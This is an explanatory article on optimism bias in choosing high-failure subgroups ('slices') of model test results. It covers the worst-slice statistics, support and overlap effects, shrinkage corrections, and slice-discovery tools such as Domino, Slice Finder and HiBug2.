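# Optimism bias in selecting high-failure subgroups for model evaluation

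## What a failure slice is, and what goes wrong when it is chosen by its failure rate

Optimism bias in subgroup selection is the overstatement of a group's failure rate that arises when an evaluator searches a model's test results for the group of examples on which the model fails most. The rate usually falls when someone measures the same group on new examples, even if the model hasn't changed and its outputs were marked correctly.

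The failure rate is the share of test examples on which a grader, which can be a person, a rule or another model, judges the model's output a failure. A slice, or subgroup, is a set of test examples that share some property, such as being photographs of vintage cars. Its definition must also work on examples nobody has tested yet, so "the forty images in this folder" doesn't define a slice. The number of examples in a slice is its support.

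### Why evaluators look for slices

An overall failure rate doesn't show which kinds of questions a model fails. In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic language model, 160 questions that each required finding a code in a document full of linked tables. The model got 58 of them wrong, about 36%. Half the questions needed a chain of three table lookups to get from a project to its code, and the model failed 65% of those but only 7.5% of the rest. The three-lookup questions are a slice, and the slice's lift is the failure rate inside it minus the failure rate outside it, here 57.5 percentage points.

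A model can also have high average accuracy while failing often on a slice. In *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues trained an image model to spot neckties, using celebrity photographs in which neckties and eyeglasses mostly appeared together. The model was right for 99.1% of people without neckties, but for only 51.9% of the people in that group who wore eyeglasses.

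In both cases the researchers planted the weakness themselves so they could check a method against a known answer. But many weaknesses occur naturally. Buolamwini and Gebru found in 2018 that leading companies' facial recognition systems were significantly less accurate on women with darker skin. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) credit that finding with helping to change how developers put together face datasets.

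### What a slice search takes in and returns

A slice search takes a finished model and a set of examples with known correct answers, and returns a short list of slices on which the model does badly. Some searches use a list of properties that the examples already have, such as the length of a question. Domino, a tool built by Eyuboglu and colleagues, instead places images and phrases in a shared numerical space, where each image lies near the phrases that describe it. It then finds regions where errors cluster and the phrases closest to each region, so it needs no list of properties. Eyuboglu and colleagues ran it on a standard image classifier that had made 155 mistakes in telling cars from other objects across 50,000 images. One slice it returned held 15 images, and the phrases pointed to photographs taken from inside a car.

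A tool like this returns a group of examples, which isn't yet a slice in the sense above. Someone has to describe the property they share before anyone can collect more examples with that property.

Johnson and colleagues showed 15 people the output of Domino, of a similar tool called PlaneSpot, and of a baseline that drew misclassified images at random. The participants wrote 180 descriptions of groups on which they thought the model did badly. The researchers could find at least 15 matching images for 136 of these descriptions, and measured the model's accuracy on a new sample that fitted each one. Only 70 of the 136 (51%) described a group on which accuracy was at least 20 percentage points below average. The share was 73% for descriptions based on Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for the random errors.

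Optimism bias does not explain the whole shortfall. A description that missed the 20-point threshold may still have named a group on which the model did 10 points worse. Wording was also part of the problem, since all three people who saw the same slice agreed on what it showed only a quarter of the time. But Johnson and colleagues also suspect that a tool designed to return high-error images may return a few unrepresentative ones from a group on which the model does well. Descriptions were no more reliable when the slice looked coherent. Those that fit at least 15 of the 20 images shown were correct 60% of the time, about the same as for the two tools' slices in general.

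Acting on a wrong description can lead to wasted work and needless delays. In an example from Johnson and colleagues, a company wrongly believes that its self-driving car misses stop signs in snow. It might send people to take photographs in snow, or delay the launch in snowy regions, even though the model does just as well there as anywhere else.

### Discovery set, holdout set and optimism

The discovery set is the set of examples and outcomes that the evaluator uses to search for slices. It serves as training data for the search and is distinct from the model's training data. The two are easy to confuse because evaluators, including Johnson and colleagues, usually run the search on a "held-out" test set, meaning one that was not used to train the model. Holding those images out of the model's training gives no protection against the bias described here, because the search still uses them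 to choose slices.

A holdout set here consists of examples whose outcomes played no part in choosing or defining the slice. If an evaluator redefines a "long questions" slice by moving its boundary from 40 words to 55 because the new boundary matches the failures better, every example whose outcome guided that change belongs to the discovery set.

The candidate family is the set of all slices that the search could have returned, including those never reported. It grows quickly. *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (León and Anderson, 2026) gives a clinical trial example with two measurements per patient and four cut points on each. Allowing subgroups that combine up to two conditions, such as "older than 60 and with a low blood count", already gives as many as 136 candidates. A reader who sees only the winning subgroup cannot tell how many candidates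 there were.

Optimism is the average amount by which a selected slice's failure rate on the discovery set exceeds its true failure rate, meaning the rate over an unlimited supply of new examples that fit the rule. The word is confusing here because the slice looks worse than it is. The optimism is about the search, which appears to have found a more severe weakness than it did. Because optimism is an average over many possible discovery sets, a particular selected slice may by luck show a failure rate below its true rate.

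### A running example

Suppose an evaluator has 5,000 prompts in 100 non-overlapping slices of 50 each. Suppose also that the model's true failure rate is exactly 10% in every slice, so no slice is weaker than the others.

The evaluator, who doesn't know this, counts the failures in each slice and picks the slice with the most. A typical slice has about 5 failures out of 50. The worst of the hundred will have about 11 on average, or about 22%. If the evaluator writes 50 new prompts that fit the same rule and runs the same model on them, the expected result is 5 failures, or 10%.

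The optimism is about 12 percentage points, on a true rate of 10%. Every count was accurate, but the 22% failure rate on those 50 prompts isn't a good estimate of the rate on any others. The rate falls all the way back to the overall average because the slices are identical by construction. Where slices truly differ, a high rate is partly luck and partly real, and only the lucky part tends to disappear.

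### Three questions about the worst slice

An evaluator who says "the worst slice fails 22% of the time" could be answering any of three questions. What is the true failure rate of the slice the search returned? What is the true failure rate of the truly worst slice? Is the returned slice any worse than the rest? In the running example, the answers are 10%, 10% and no. With real data, the first two rates can differ, and the returned slice can be worse than the rest without being the worst.

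Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, separate two of these for business experiments, in which a company tries several versions of something and adopts the one that scored best. Their argument carries over to slices if "best" becomes "most failures". Write s for the slice the search returned and w for the truly worst slice in the candidate family. Then

observed(s) − true(s) = [observed(s) − true(w)] + [true(w) − true(s)]

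The left side is how far the returned slice's figure overstates its own true rate, and its average over discovery sets is the optimism. The first bracket is how far the same figure overstates the true rate of the truly worst slice. The last bracket, which Berman and colleagues call regret, is how far the returned slice's true rate falls below that of the truly worst slice. Suppose the returned slice shows 30% and has a true rate of 18%, while the truly worst slice has a true rate of 21% but happened to fail less often than usual in the discovery set. The figure is then 12 points too high for the returned slice and 9 points too high for the truly worst one, and the regret is 3 points.

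Regret can't be negative, so the reported failure rate overstates the returned slice's true rate by at least as much as it overstates the truly worst slice's. A figure like the 30% here tends to overstate even the worst slice's true rate, because the highest of several noisy rates has an expected value at least as high as the highest true rate.

The right remedy depends on the question. In Berman and colleagues' simulations, no single correction did best on every target, and uncorrected scores were best for picking the winner whenever the options really differed. If that holds for slices (their basic case has two options, while an evaluator may have a hundred slices), an evaluator can probably use the raw ranking to decide where to look next. An evaluator who wants to report the chosen slice's failure rate can't rely on the raw score.

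The truly worst slice may also be missing from the candidate family. Domino performed best in its developers' own tests, yet it missed more than 60% of the coherent weak slices they had planted. Even a perfect estimate for the returned slice therefore does not give an upper bound on how badly the model does elsewhere.

Lift measures how much worse the returned slice is than the rest. In the running example, the selected slice has an observed lift of about 12 points but a true lift of zero. When an evaluator reports many slices at once, the natural concern is the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false.

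Repantis and colleagues report a real case similar to the running example. They tested 34 properties of questions from LongBench v2, a public benchmark built on long documents, and one passed their screen for chance differences. The property was having text dense in entity phrases (roughly, names), and questions with it had a failure rate 36 points *lower* than the others on the discovery set. Their search ranked differences by size in either direction, so the same bias applies. On the holdout set the difference was 5 points. Repantis and colleagues consider the drop consistent with exaggeration by selection, but they don't claim that the true difference is zero, and the holdout figure is also noisy.

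The chain-of-lookups slice's lift also fell sharply, from 67 points on the discovery set to 48 on the holdout set, but 48 points is still a serious weakness. The discovery set can overstate a weakness that is real, so we can't judge from the drop alone whether a slice is worse than the rest.

### Where the idea comes from

The oldest idea related to optimism bias is regression to the mean, the tendency of things that stood out on one noisy measurement to stand out less on the next. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* traces it to Francis Galton, who noticed over a century ago that tall parents have, on average, children shorter than themselves. It also notes that groups with an extreme first average tend to move back toward the mean, which is the case that matters for slices. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* gives the example of a student with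 an extremely high midterm mark, who will on average do less extremely well in the final, despite being no less able, because part of the midterm mark was luck.

The technical term "optimism" comes from work on prediction rules. In *Estimating the Error Rate of a Prediction Rule*, Efron (1983) gave that name to the difference between a rule's true error rate and its apparent error rate, the share of cases it gets wrong in the data used to build it. Optimism tends to grow as a rule gets more freedom to fit its data. In Efron's simulations with 14 cases, the apparent error rate averaged 26% and the true rate 36% when the rule used two predictors, compared with 7% and 25% when it used five.

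Efron (1986), in *How Biased Is the Apparent Error Rate of a Prediction Rule?*, attributed the bias to using the same data to fit a rule and to check it. In his example, a rule that used distance to predict whether a football player's field goal attempts would succeed got 31 of 100 kicks wrong, and he estimated that this understated the true error rate by only 1.2 percentage points. When he fitted the rule to a random 20 of the kicks, the estimated understatement rose to 6.6 points.

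In Efron's setting, the apparent error is too low because fitting the rule and measuring its error use the same data. A slice search also uses the same data twice, to choose the slice and to measure its error, but it selects for high error, so the apparent error is too high.

Medical statisticians applied the idea to models that predict patients' outcomes. Harrell, Lee and Mark warned in *Multivariable prognostic models* (1996) that careless modelling produces inaccurate predictions for new patients. A resampling correction named after Harrell is still in standard use. *Estimand-specific bootstrap confidence intervals after optimism correction for prediction models* (Takano, Nishida and colleagues, 2026) defines optimism much as Efron did, as the overestimation of a model's performance when it is evaluated on the sample used to build it.

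The closest precedent for slices is the search for patient subgroups in clinical trials. When a drug shows no overall effect, the team looks for a subgroup of patients it helped or harmed and reports the one with the largest estimated effect. León and Anderson call the resulting overstatement the winner's curse, a general term for the upward bias in an estimate selected because it was the largest. They aim to estimate the effect in the subgroup the search returned, as distinct from the effect in a hypothetical true subgroup.

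The optimism comes from taking the maximum over many candidates, not from how the effect is estimated within each one, so a more careful estimate inside every subgroup doesn't remove it. A slice's failure rate is just one count divided by another, with no model to overfit, and the worst of the hundred identical slices still comes out at about 22%.

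## How much of a slice's failure rate comes from selection

About 12 of the 22 points in the running example come from picking the highest of a hundred noisy counts. An evaluator can calculate this in advance from the number of slices, the number of examples in each, and how much their true failure rates differ.

### Why the highest rate is too high

The observed failure rate of slice k is its true rate plus noise:

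observed(k) = true(k) + noise(k)

The noise in a slice's observed failure rate comes from which prompts happened to end up in the test set and, if the model's outputs vary from run to run, from which outputs it produced. If an evaluator picks a slice before looking at any outcomes, the observed rate is right on average.

Selecting the slice with the highest observed failure rate biases the reported rate upward. Suppose two slices both have a true rate of 10%, and each independently shows either 6% or 14% with equal probability. In three of the four equally likely outcomes, at least one slice shows 14%, so the evaluator reports 14%. The evaluator reports 6% only when both slices show 6%. The reported rate therefore averages 12%, although each slice's observed rate averages 10%. This happens because when noise lowers only one slice's rate, the evaluator reports the other slice.

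Jensen's inequality makes this general. For any convex function (one whose graph never bends downward), the average of the function's values is at least the function's value at the average. The maximum is convex, so

E[max observed(k)] ≥ max E[observed(k)] = max true(k)

where E stands for the average over many possible discovery sets. Berman and colleagues use the same step for business experiments. It doesn't require the slices to be equal, independent or normally distributed. The two sides match only when one of the truly worst slices always comes out on top, whatever the noise. But the inequality gives only the direction of the bias, and its size takes more assumptions.

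### An approximation for equal slices

Suppose K slices all have the true rate p and the support n. The standard deviation of the noise in each is σ = √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 4.2 percentage points in the running example. A common approximation for the optimism is

σ√(2 ln K)

This is really an upper limit for normally distributed noise, and *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025) has a short proof. Take any positive number δ. The exponential of δ times the highest noise is one of the K exponentials of δ times each slice's noise, so it can't exceed their sum. With normal noise, each of those exponentials averages exp(σ²δ²/2), and the sum averages K times that. Taking logarithms, applying Jensen's inequality once more and dividing by δ gives

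E[highest noise] ≤ (ln K)/δ + σ²δ/2

The right side is smallest at δ = √(2 ln K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 ln K). The proof does not assume that the slices are independent.

For K = 100 slices, the limit √(2 ln K)σ is 3.03σ, or 12.9 points. The expected maximum of 100 independent normal variables is 2.51σ, or 10.6 points, so the limit is about a fifth too high. It is almost 40% too high for 10 slices and about 15% too high for 1,000. *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018) gives the next term in the expansion. For independent normal noise, subtracting (ln ln K + ln 4π − 1.154)/√(8 ln K) from √(2 ln K) lowers the 100-slice figure from 3.03σ to 2.56σ.

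The approximation is also too high when slices overlap or have different true failure rates. But it can be too low, because failure counts aren't normally distributed. When failures are rare, a slice's count can be much further above its expected value than below it.

### The exact calculation

For independent slices of equal support there's no need to approximate. Let F(c) be the probability that one slice has at most c failures, which comes from the binomial distribution. The worst count is at most c only if all K slices have at most c failures, and that has probability F(c) raised to the power K. So

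P(worst count = c) = F(c)^K − F(c − 1)^K

*Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning* (Yauney and Mimno, 2024) applies this formula to a different search, in which a researcher tries many prompts and keeps the one with the highest accuracy.

In the running example, a given slice has a 0.94% chance of 11 or more failures out of 50. An evaluator who picked a slice in advance and saw that many failures would have good reason to suspect a real weakness. Among 100 slices, though, at least one reaches 11 failures 61% of the time. The highest failure count among the 100 slices is 10, 11 or 12 in 82% of discovery sets, and 8 or lower in only about 0.3%. It averages 10.9, a failure rate of 21.9%.

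The table changes one quantity at a time from that case. All slices in a row have the same true failure rate, so the whole excess is optimism bias.

| Slices | Support | True rate | Expected worst rate | Optimism (points) | σ√(2 ln K) (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 10% | 21.9% | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| 10 | 50 | 10% | 16.9% | 6.9 | 9.1 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 10% | 25.9% | 15.9 | 15.8 |
| 100 | 20 | 10% | 29.6% | 19.6 | 20.4 |
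| 100 | 200 | 10% | 15.7% | 5.7 | 6.4 |
| 100 | 500 | 10% | 13.5% | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| 100 | 50 | 2% | 8.3% | 6.3 | 6.0 |
| 100 | 50 | 30% | 46.8% | 16.8 | 19.7 |

Support matters more than the number of slices. Cutting support from 50 to 20 adds almost 8 points, and raising it from 50 to 500 removes more than 8. Going from 100 slices to 1,000 adds 4 points.

When the true failure rate is lower, selection inflates the worst slice's measured rate by fewer percentage points but by a larger proportion. The measured rate is about one and a half times the true rate when the true rate is 30%, and four times when it is 2%. So a model that rarely fails can still appear to have a slice with a severe problem.

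Yauney and Mimno found that accounting for the number of prompts tried can change whether a model appears to beat random guessing. They tested six small open-weight language models on 16 multiple-choice tasks, trying up to 200 sets of worked examples in the prompt for each combination. In 255 of 288 experiments, the best prompt beat the accuracy expected from a single random guesser. But in 56 of those 255 (22%), it did not beat the accuracy expected from the best of as many random guessers as there were prompts.

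Their results also show how much a larger test set helps. On a two-option task with 100 questions, the best of 10 random guessers averages 57.5%. With 1,000 questions, it takes more than 10,000 guessers to reach the same average.

### Why small slices come out on top

Real searches rarely compare slices of equal size, and the smallest slices have the noisiest rates. Suppose 90 slices hold 200 prompts each and 10 slices hold 20 prompts each, all with a true failure rate of 10%. The small slices contain about 1% of the prompts, but one of them has the highest observed failure rate, with no large slice tied, about 81% of the time.

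A slice of 20 prompts needs only 4 failures to show a 20% failure rate, while a slice of 200 needs 40. A search that ranks slices by failure rate therefore favours the slices with the least data. Ranking by number of failures would favour large slices instead, simply because they contain more prompts.

Combining properties often produces small slices. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) describes an evaluation set of 5,000 diabetes patients that includes 2,689 women, 620 women over 80, and 6 Hispanic women over 80. Splitting the patients by gender, age and race or ethnicity gives 32 groups, of which 8 have fewer than 10 patients and nearly half have fewer than 25. In a group of 6 patients, one extra error raises the failure rate by 17 percentage points.

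### Why overlapping slices add less bias

A candidate family usually contains many slices that share examples, such as "questions over 40 words" and "questions over 45 words". If an unusually large number of the shared questions fail, both failure rates rise. Including the second slice in the search therefore adds little to the chance of an extreme result.

If two slices of 50 prompts each have a true failure rate of 10% and share no prompts, the higher of their two measured rates averages 12.4%. If they share 40 prompts, it averages 11.0%, because only the 10 prompts unique to each slice can make the rates differ.

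The general rule for normal noise is the Sudakov–Fernique inequality, which *Extrema of the two-dimensional Discrete Gaussian Free Field* (2017) states in terms of the distance between two variables, meaning the typical size of their difference. If every pair in one collection is at least as far apart as the matching pair in another, the first collection's expected maximum is at least as large. Sharing examples reduces the distance between two slices' noise, so it reduces the optimism.

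An evaluator with 10,000 heavily overlapping slices can therefore treat the figure for 10,000 independent slices as a rough ceiling, though it may be much too high. To get a tighter figure, the evaluator needs to know which examples the slices share.

### When slices truly differ

So far every slice has had the same true failure rate, which is the worst case for the evaluator. When the true rates differ, the optimism bias depends on how far apart they are.

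*A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) notes that the bias is especially large when many candidates are close competitors for first place. The bias is small when one slice is far ahead. For example, if one slice of 50 examples has a true failure rate of 40% and the other 99 slices have a true rate of 10%, the 40% slice almost always has the highest observed rate, and the bias is only about 0.2 percentage points.

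Most cases lie in between. A simple model for them treats the slices' true rates as draws from a distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ, and adds independent noise with standard deviation σ. The observed rates then have a variance of τ² + σ², and only τ² of it reflects real differences. If both distributions are normal, the expected true rate of a slice is

μ + [τ²/(τ² + σ²)] × (observed rate − μ)

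The fraction in brackets is the share of the observed excess that should persist. It is close to 1 when the noise is small compared with the real differences between slices. When there are no real differences, as in the running example, τ is zero and none of the excess should persist.

A beta distribution suits failure rates better than a normal one because, like them, it stays between 0 and 1. Combining it with binomial counts gives the beta-binomial model. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) applies this to an AI model's accuracy on separate benchmark tasks, where it reduces the noise in results for tasks with few questions.

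Suppose the true rates have a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of 5 points, and that a slice has 11 failures in 50. The matching beta distribution has parameters 3.5 and 31.5. In effect, the evaluator starts out as if 35 prompts from the slice had already produced 3.5 failures. The update just adds the new counts, the same rule that *Bayesian-Agent* (2026) uses to track how reliably an AI agent's skills work:

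(3.5 + 11)/(35 + 50) = 14.5/85 = 17.1%

The slice's observed failure rate was 12 points above the mean, and about 7 of those points should persist. The variance formula gives the same answer. With τ² at 0.0025 and the average noise variance σ² at 0.00175, the share that should persist is 0.0025/0.00425, or 59%. This is only an expectation, and the slice's true rate still has a standard deviation of about 4 points around 17%, so 12% and 22% are both quite possible.

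The number of prompts in a slice strongly affects how much of its excess failure rate comes from selection. With the same spread of true rates, a slice of 20 prompts keeps 36% of its excess on average, while a slice of 200 keeps 85%. A 12-point excess would shrink to about 4 points in the small slice and about 10 in the large one.

The formula does not depend on K, the number of slices searched. If the evaluator knows the distribution of true rates, a slice with 11 failures in 50 has an expected true rate of 17% whether it was the worst of 100 slices or the only one examined. A larger search increases the optimism because it tends to find more extreme counts. Under this model, the worst of 100 slices averages 15.6 failures in 50, or 31%, while its true rate averages 22%. The optimism is about 9 points, compared with 12 when all the slices were identical.

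These estimates depend on τ, the standard deviation of the true failure rates. If τ were 2 points, the expected true rate of the 11-in-50 slice would be 12%. If τ were 10 points, it would be 20%. Evaluators have to estimate τ from the same noisy observed rates.

### Why the spread between slices looks too large

The standard deviation of the observed rates, the obvious estimate of τ, is too high. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) studied this problem in fairness testing, where evaluators summarise how much a model's performance differs between groups of people. The measures it examined, such as the gap between the best and worst group, the average distance from the mean, and the variance across groups, all overstated the true differences.

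For the variance, they derived the exact size of the error:

E[observed variance across groups] = true variance across groups + average of σₖ²

where σₖ² is the noise variance of group k's own measurement. Each group's noise spreads the observed values further apart, and averaging over more groups doesn't remove it.

In one simulation, 100 groups of 50 people all had a true accuracy of 80%. The true variance between groups was therefore zero, but the formula gives an expected observed variance of 0.0032, or a standard deviation of nearly 6 percentage points. Another simulation divided 5,000 people evenly into between 5 and 150 groups. The overstatement grew with the number of groups because each group got smaller. A developer comparing 15 age groups with 40 language groups might therefore conclude that the model's performance varies more by language than by age, even if the true differences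 were the same size.

Because the extra term is known, an evaluator can subtract an estimate of it. Lum and colleagues trace this correction to 1954 work by the statistician William Cochran. The bootstrap, a common way to get error bars, draws repeated samples from the data, and each resample adds more noise to rates that were already noisy, so Lum and colleagues subtract both layers of noise. In simulations where the groups were truly equal, 95% intervals for the uncorrected variance never contained the true value. Where the groups differed, these intervals contained it 10% to 15% of the time. Intervals with the double correction contained it 93% to 99.7% of the time across all the scenarios.

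They then tried both versions on the Adult income data, a standard benchmark of 48,842 records from the 1994 US census. They trained a model to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year and compared its performance across five racial groups, eight age groups and their 40 combinations. The two versions differed most on the true positive rate, the share of actual high earners whom the model identified. The uncorrected intervals excluded zero, which suggested with high confidence that the rate differed by race and by age, but the corrected intervals included zero.

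That result doesn't show that the model treats the groups equally, because the smallest age group had too few people to rule out a large difference. It made up 0.1% of the test set, or about 15 people, and only the high earners among them count toward the true positive rate. The uncorrected analysis was still wrong to present the difference as established.

An evaluator in the running example would make the same mistake by taking the whole observed variance (about 0.0018) as τ². Since σ² is also 0.0018, the evaluator would expect half of the worst slice's excess to persist and would estimate its true rate at 16%, when it is 10%.

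### How a search gets larger than it looks

Every calculation that uses K needs the size of the candidate family, and evaluators can easily undercount it.

Combining properties is the most common reason. With 20 yes-or-no properties, an evaluator has 40 single-condition slices, such as "mentions a date" and "doesn't mention a date". There are 760 slices with two conditions and 9,120 with three. Adding conditions also makes the slices smaller. If each property splits 5,000 prompts in half and the properties are unrelated, a single condition leaves 2,500 prompts and three conditions leave 625.

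At a true rate of 10%, σ√(2 ln K) is 1.6 points for the 40 single-condition slices and 5.1 points for the three-condition slices. These are upper bounds because the slices overlap. More of the increase comes from the smaller support than from the larger number of slices, so limiting only the number of candidates would leave the larger part of it in place.

Cut points add candidates less visibly. To define a slice such as "long questions", an evaluator has to choose a minimum length. Nine possible cut points give 18 slices that lie above or below one cut point and 36 that lie between two. An evaluator who tries all 54 and reports the worst has searched 54 slices on one property. Neighbouring cut points give nearly the same slice, so the bias is smaller than for 54 independent slices, but it isn't zero.

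For the same reason, adding more cut points doesn't make the bias grow without limit. Counting candidates stops being useful once the boundary can take any value. Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023), in *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, study the more general case of tuning a decision rule's settings to get the best result on a dataset and then judging the rule on the same data. Jensen's inequality again shows, without counting candidates, that the result looks better than it will on new data. Their setting is business decisions such as choosing investments, but tuning a slice boundary to get the highest failure rate fits the same description.

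Selection can inflate a slice's failure rate more when a tool fits the clusters to the errors. The 5,000 prompts in the running example contain about 500 failures. If a tool could draw a boundary around any set of prompts, it could return 50 of those failures as a slice with an observed failure rate of 100%, even though the true rate would still be 10%. Actual tools require the members of a cluster to resemble each other, which limits how closely a boundary can follow the errors. The remaining optimism depends on that limit. It can't be judged from the number of clusters in the output, or hardly at all, because a tool that reports 10 clusters may have fitted all 10 boundaries to the failures.

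Slices that an evaluator tried and dropped also count as searched. Someone who checks questions about medicine, finds nothing, and moves on to law, history and cooking has searched all four subjects, even if the report mentions only cooking.

Finance has a standard way of handling this. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026), a study of automated trading, records every trial in a ledger and compares each strategy's result with the expected best result from that many strategies with no skill. The ledger held 545 trials when the planned strategies were judged, including many that measured something other than trading returns. It held 1,620 by the end of the exploratory work, so the exploratory strategies had to clear a higher bar.

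An evaluator without such a ledger will compare the worst slice with the wrong figure. If the search covered 1,000 slices of 50 but the evaluator remembers only 100, an observed rate of 26% will look 4 points higher than chance would explain, even though 26% is the rate chance would produce across all 1,000.

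## Choosing candidate slices and screening out chance findings

An evaluator can limit optimism bias before the search by restricting which slices the search may return. After the search, statistical tests on the discovery set can remove slices whose failure rates chance alone would explain. The restriction affects these tests because they must account for every candidate slice, and some families of candidates are much easier to count than others.

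### Categories fixed in advance

Chance has the least influence on which categories look worst when the evaluator lists named categories before seeing any outcomes. The evaluator then measures the failure rate in each category and sorts the results. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, used such a list to audit COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants on how likely they are to reoffend. The list contained several dozen groups formed from race, sex and age. The number of groups is known, and the evaluator can't redraw their boundaries to include a few more errors.

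Using a fixed list of slices doesn't remove the bias. The running example has a fixed list of 100, and the worst of them still looks 12 points worse than it is. A fixed list also can't reveal a weakness nobody thought of. Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018) point out in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* that practitioners often can't name all the important weak slices in advance, even after exploring the data for a long time.

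### Combinations of properties

Slice Finder, the tool that Chung and colleagues built for this problem, searches combinations such as "lives in Germany and is male". It first cuts numeric properties into ranges. Then it checks every slice with one condition, every slice with two, and so on. For each slice it compares the model's average loss (a measure of how wrong the predictions are) inside and outside:

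effect size = √2 × (loss inside − loss outside) / √(variance inside + variance outside)

An effect size of 1 means the two groups' losses differ by about one standard deviation. The tool keeps a slice if its effect size reaches a user-set threshold and it passes a significance test. It doesn't add conditions to a slice that already qualifies, and it lists slices by fewest conditions, then by largest size. These rules steer the search away from tiny slices, and the fixed ranges stop it from fitting boundaries to the errors.

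Small slices still had the largest effect sizes. In census data on 30,000 people, the first slice returned for an income-prediction model was 14,065 married people, with an effect size of 0.58. The top five also included 94 people with a capital gain of exactly $3,103 and 67 with a gain of exactly $4,386, with effect sizes of 0.87 and 0.94. The model may really do worse on the people in these small slices, but noise would produce the same pattern.

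Sagadeeva and Boehm's SliceLine (2021) combines a scoring function with an efficient search algorithm for the same kind of slice. Faster searches save computing time but also let an evaluator try more combinations, which enlarges the candidate family.

### Trees and boxes

Slice Finder offers a decision tree as an alternative search method. The tree splits the examples at whichever cut best separates the errors from the rest, then splits each part again. Because it chooses its own boundaries, it can isolate very small groups. On the same census data, one of the tree's top five slices combined four conditions, including a capital gain between $7,298 and $8,614, and held seven people. Another held five people and had the highest effect size in the list, at 1.07. Chung and colleagues assumed for this comparison that every slice was statistically significant, so they did not use a significance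 test to remove any.

Friedman and Fisher's bump hunting, from 1999, looks for boxes, which are slices defined by upper and lower limits on numeric properties. It starts with a box that holds every example, tries removing a small share of the examples, say 5%, from each end of each property's range, and keeps the trim that leaves the highest failure rate. It repeats this until the box reaches a minimum support, then tries widening the box again. With ten properties, the search compares 20 possible trims at each step, and it takes about 90 steps to get from 5,000 prompts to 50. A single slice is therefore the result of some 1,800 comparisons, all made on discovery-set outcomes.

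### Clusters in an embedding space

Domino searches for clusters of errors in an embedding space, a shared numerical representation of images and phrases. Spotlight, by d'Eon and colleagues, searches for dense regions of high loss in the tested model's internal representation. Neither tool works from a list of candidate slices that an evaluator could count.

Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, describe a tool called MCSD that makes the freedom to fit noise explicit. It links each example to its nearest neighbours, then chooses the set of examples that maximises

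total loss + λ × number of links inside the set

up to a fixed maximum size. If λ were zero, the tool would simply return the examples with the highest losses, whatever they were about. A larger λ forces the chosen examples to resemble each other. The setting therefore controls how closely a slice can follow the errors, and nothing in the formula shows which value is safe.

On a benchmark with planted weak slices, 47% to 61% of MCSD's ten top-ranked examples belonged to the planted slice, depending on the type of weakness. The figures were 36% to 53% for Domino and 29% to 43% for Spotlight. These scores measure whether a tool finds the right group, so a tool could score well and still overstate the group's failure rate.

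Some tools cluster only the errors. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) does this for image models that predict readable concepts, such as "dark skin", and then predict a label from those concepts. Every example in such a cluster is a failure, so the cluster's failure rate is always 100%. To get a failure rate that can be tested, an evaluator has to turn the cluster's concepts into a rule and apply it to all the examples, including those the model handled correctly.

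### Descriptions written by a language model

Language models can now write the properties. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) uses GPT to propose attributes of the main object, the background and the whole image, and then to label every image with them. The tool lists all combinations of these labels and flags those on which the model being evaluated scores at least 0.2 below its average. On photographs of five kinds of bear, using combinations of three attributes, it flagged 1,086, 499 and 384 slices for three different classifiers.

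At least some of these weaknesses seem to be real. Adding training images chosen from the worst slices raised the first classifier's accuracy on a separate test set from 78.0% to 83.9%, compared with 81.7% for images chosen at random. This result supports the list as a whole, but any one of the 1,086 slices could still be a chance finding.

Chen and colleagues also found that four object detectors shared 86% of their worst slices on average, which they attribute to the difficulty of the task. This agreement is weaker evidence of difficulty than it seems, because all four detectors were tested on the same images. If a slice happens to contain several unusually hard images, every model will do badly on it, even though they might all do fine on new images that fit the same description.

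*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces label combinations with full descriptions, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". A language model proposes the descriptions, and a vision model scores how well each part of an image fits them, from 0 to 1. For each description, the tool sorts the parts by score, fits a line relating score to error within a sliding window, and keeps the description if the slope in any window exceeds 0.2.

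Taking the steepest slope across windows adds another search within each hypothesis. A window can hold as few as five image parts. If their scores run evenly from 0.55 to 0.95 and only the highest-scoring part is an error, the slope is 2, ten times the threshold. Zhang and colleagues also tried a rank-correlation test with a significance requirement. It did about as well, and its results stayed stable after a correction for multiple testing, so it looks like the safer choice.

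Their evaluation compared 102 slices described by hypotheses with 3,666 of HiBug2's label combinations. It found that 74% of the hypotheses matched an expert-defined weakness, compared with 36% of the combinations. Gemini 2.5 Pro both wrote the hypotheses and judged the matches. The benchmark replaced all model errors outside the expert-defined slices with correct answers. This removed most of the scattered errors that produce chance findings, so the results are weak evidence of how many false slices the tool would return in ordinary use.

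If a language model lists candidate slices from a description of the task alone, the list can be treated like categories fixed in advance. Chen and colleagues asked GPT to predict weak slices without giving it any information about the tested model. Performance on the predicted slices averaged 18% lower for image classification and 27% lower for locating people's joints. Since no outcomes guided the choice of slices, selection didn't inflate these average drops. But if the language model is given the failures and asked to explain them, the candidate family includes every description it could have written, which nobody can count.

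### Minimum support and size penalties

The simplest defence is to exclude small slices. HiBug2 drops any slice with fewer than 10 images, and all further combinations built on it, since adding a condition can't add images. Ten is a low minimum. If the classifier's true error rate on a 10-image slice were 22%, the same as on the separate test set, five or more errors would put the slice over the 0.2 threshold. That would happen by chance in about 48 of every thousand such slices. One wrongly labelled image could also move the slice's error rate by up to 10 points.

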